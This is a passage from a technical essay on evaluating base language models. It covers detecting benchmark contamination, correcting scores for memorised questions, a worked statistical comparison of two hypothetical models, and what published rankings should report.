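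The third method lets a base model keep writing after it has answered. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies it to four public base models and 20 benchmarks, and counts a question as leaked only if the model writes out the full text, options and reference answer of a question that was not in its prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval and 85 percent of OpenBookQA. In one run it wrote out four HumanEval problems in their original order and copied a misspelling. An exact copy of a long question is much stronger evidence of a leak than a low loss. The method can still produce false positives, since all four models appeared to leak 13 to 14 percent of WinoGrande, whose questions come in near-identical pairs.

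The same work recomputes each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE falls from 85.2 to 68.6, from first to last of the four, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base falls only from 78.0 to 76.5. This correction is too severe to estimate ability, because a model that had never seen the leaked questions would still have answered some of them correctly. ERNIE's corrected score on OpenBookQA is 14.2 percent, but only 14.6 percent of the questions were not flagged as leaked, so it got about 97 percent of those right. Either ERNIE is good at the test or the method missed some leaks, and the score doesn't show which.

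Wei and colleagues propose a correction for memorisation in which developers deliberately insert some test questions into the training data and use them to learn how to convert a model's loss on a question into the probability that it has memorised that question. Suppose a model answers a question correctly, the probability of memorisation is 0.9, and a model that had not seen the question would be right with probability 0.6. The question then counts as 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 of a correct answer. About ten inserted questions were enough to calibrate the memorisation estimate, but estimating how a model that had not seen the questions would answer took far more data. Outsiders can't use the method without the developer's help.

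Leaks during fine-tuning can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on three copies of six benchmarks alongside ordinary data beat a model trained on a similar amount of clean data by an average of 10.8 points. Later training can make leaks harder to find. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the effect of leaked answers grows with repetition and can fade as training continues. Earlier work had found that Qwen2.5-Math could complete many MATH problems word for word, but when Anand tested two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from it, they showed almost none of this recall. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw the test.

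This is a reason to choose a base model by its loss on text written after the model's release. That text cannot be in the training data, whereas most public benchmarks are years old and could have leaked into it.

### A worked decision

Suppose two base models, X and Y, must each pick the better reply in 2,000 pairs of short replies. The numbers here are invented. X has a loss of 0.62 bits per byte and an accuracy of 81.0 percent, and Y has a loss of 0.65 and an accuracy of 83.5 percent. Both models are right on 1,500 pairs and wrong on 210. Only Y is right on 170 pairs, and only X is right on 120.

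The loss figures already use the same unseen text and the same unit. Over 400 documents, the paired difference has a standard error of 0.005 bits per byte, so X's lead of 0.03 is six standard errors. X also leads on a second collection of documents, so its advantage does not depend on one kind of text.

For accuracy, the paired statistic is

(170 − 120) ÷ √(170 + 120) = 2.9

and the 95 percent confidence interval for Y's lead runs from 0.8 to 4.2 points. This assumes independent pairs. If the 2,000 pairs came from 100 templates of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the standard error would be 1.7 times as large and the statistic would fall to 1.7. Suppose the calculation by template gives a factor of only 1.2. The statistic is then about 2.4, and Y's lead is still probably real.

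The remaining checks give these results:

| Check | X | Y | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte after refitting confidence | 0.618 | 0.644 | Poor calibration explains only 0.004 of the 0.030 gap |
| Accuracy on the deciding words alone | 81.5% | 84.2% | Y's lead comes from the words that distinguish the replies |
| Option letters, both orders, no worked examples | 53.0% | 55.5% | Neither model follows the format, so the result says little |
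| Option letters, both orders, five worked examples | 82.0% | 85.0% | The ranking survives a second scoring method |
| Written answers that match the chosen letter | 97% | 98% | The letter score predicts what the models write |

A leak is the main remaining explanation for Y's lead. If Y's true accuracy were 81 percent, it would need to have memorised about 260 of the 2,000 pairs to gain 50 right answers, since it would have got most of them right anyway. The evaluator can test for a leak directly by scoring both models on new pairs. Because the models differ on 14.5 percent of pairs, a lead of 2.5 points needs about 1,800 new pairs to have an 80 percent chance of reaching a statistic of 2. If Y alone is right on 150 of those and X alone on 110, Y's lead is 2.2 points and the statistic is 2.5, so a leak is unlikely to explain most of the original lead.

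Y is the better choice for judging pairs. The test closely matches that task, and Y keeps its lead under a different scoring method and on a new set of pairs. X predicts ordinary text better, but that doesn't help it pick replies. The expected gain from using Y is about 25 more correct choices per 1,000 pairs, though it could be as small as 8. The evaluator should still show Y every pair in both orders and average the margins.

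For a base model to be trained further, the evidence favours X, but less strongly. Zhang and colleagues found that a base model's loss predicts its results after fine-tuning, but loss is a weaker guide for two models as close as X and Y. A short, identical fine-tuning run of both models on the intended task is therefore worth doing. Suppose it brings X to 90.0 percent and Y to 89.0 percent on 2,000 new pairs, with only X right on 90 pairs and only Y right on 70. The statistic is 1.6, which is too small to show that X is better at this task. But Y has lost its lead, which suggests that it had had more practice with this kind of question, and X's lower loss makes it the safer starting point for other tasks.

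If refitting had lowered Y's loss to 0.615, Y would have been the better candidate for both further training and judging. If Y's lead had disappeared on new pairs, X would have been the better choice for further training, and whichever model was cheaper to run would have been used as the judge.

### What a published ranking should report

Readers can carry out these checks only if the publisher provides the necessary details. For each score, a ranking should give:

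- the scoring method, and for generated answers the rule for reading the choice from the text
- any normalisation, such as division by tokens or bytes, and for loss the test text, its date and the unit
- the prompt format, including the wording, the number of worked examples and the order of the options
- the result for every item, with the margin or the generated text
- the uncertainty, including the number of questions, the number of independent groups they fall into, and the interval for the difference between models

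Item-level results matter most when comparing two models, because similar totals can hide very different patterns. In Luo and colleagues' results, a version of Phi-3-mini got 3,253 of 5,761 questions right, and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters got 3,239. Only one of the two models was right on 2,158 of the questions, which gives a paired statistic of 0.3. The totals therefore give no reason to prefer either model, but the results on some tasks give a clear reason to anyone who cares about those tasks. Phi got 92 percent of questions about the order of adjectives right, compared with 56 percent for DeepSeek, while DeepSeek got 61 percent of questions about counting objects right, compared with 39 percent for Phi.

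Miller recommends publishing the paired difference between two models with its standard error and the correlation between their scores. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends reporting every combination of prompt and scoring method that the evaluators tried, and keeping the raw text so others can rescore it. Reporting every combination guards against choosing whichever one gives the preferred model the highest score.

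Some reporting standards already cover part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, requires at least a measure of statistical uncertainty and gives full credit only if the report also states the number of runs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) provides a common file format with optional sections for confidence intervals, generation settings and item-level results. Results for 2,000 pairs and two models fit in a very small file, so size is no obstacle to publishing them. Babarytskyi and colleagues published every model's score on every pair, so anyone can repeat the paired tests without running a model.
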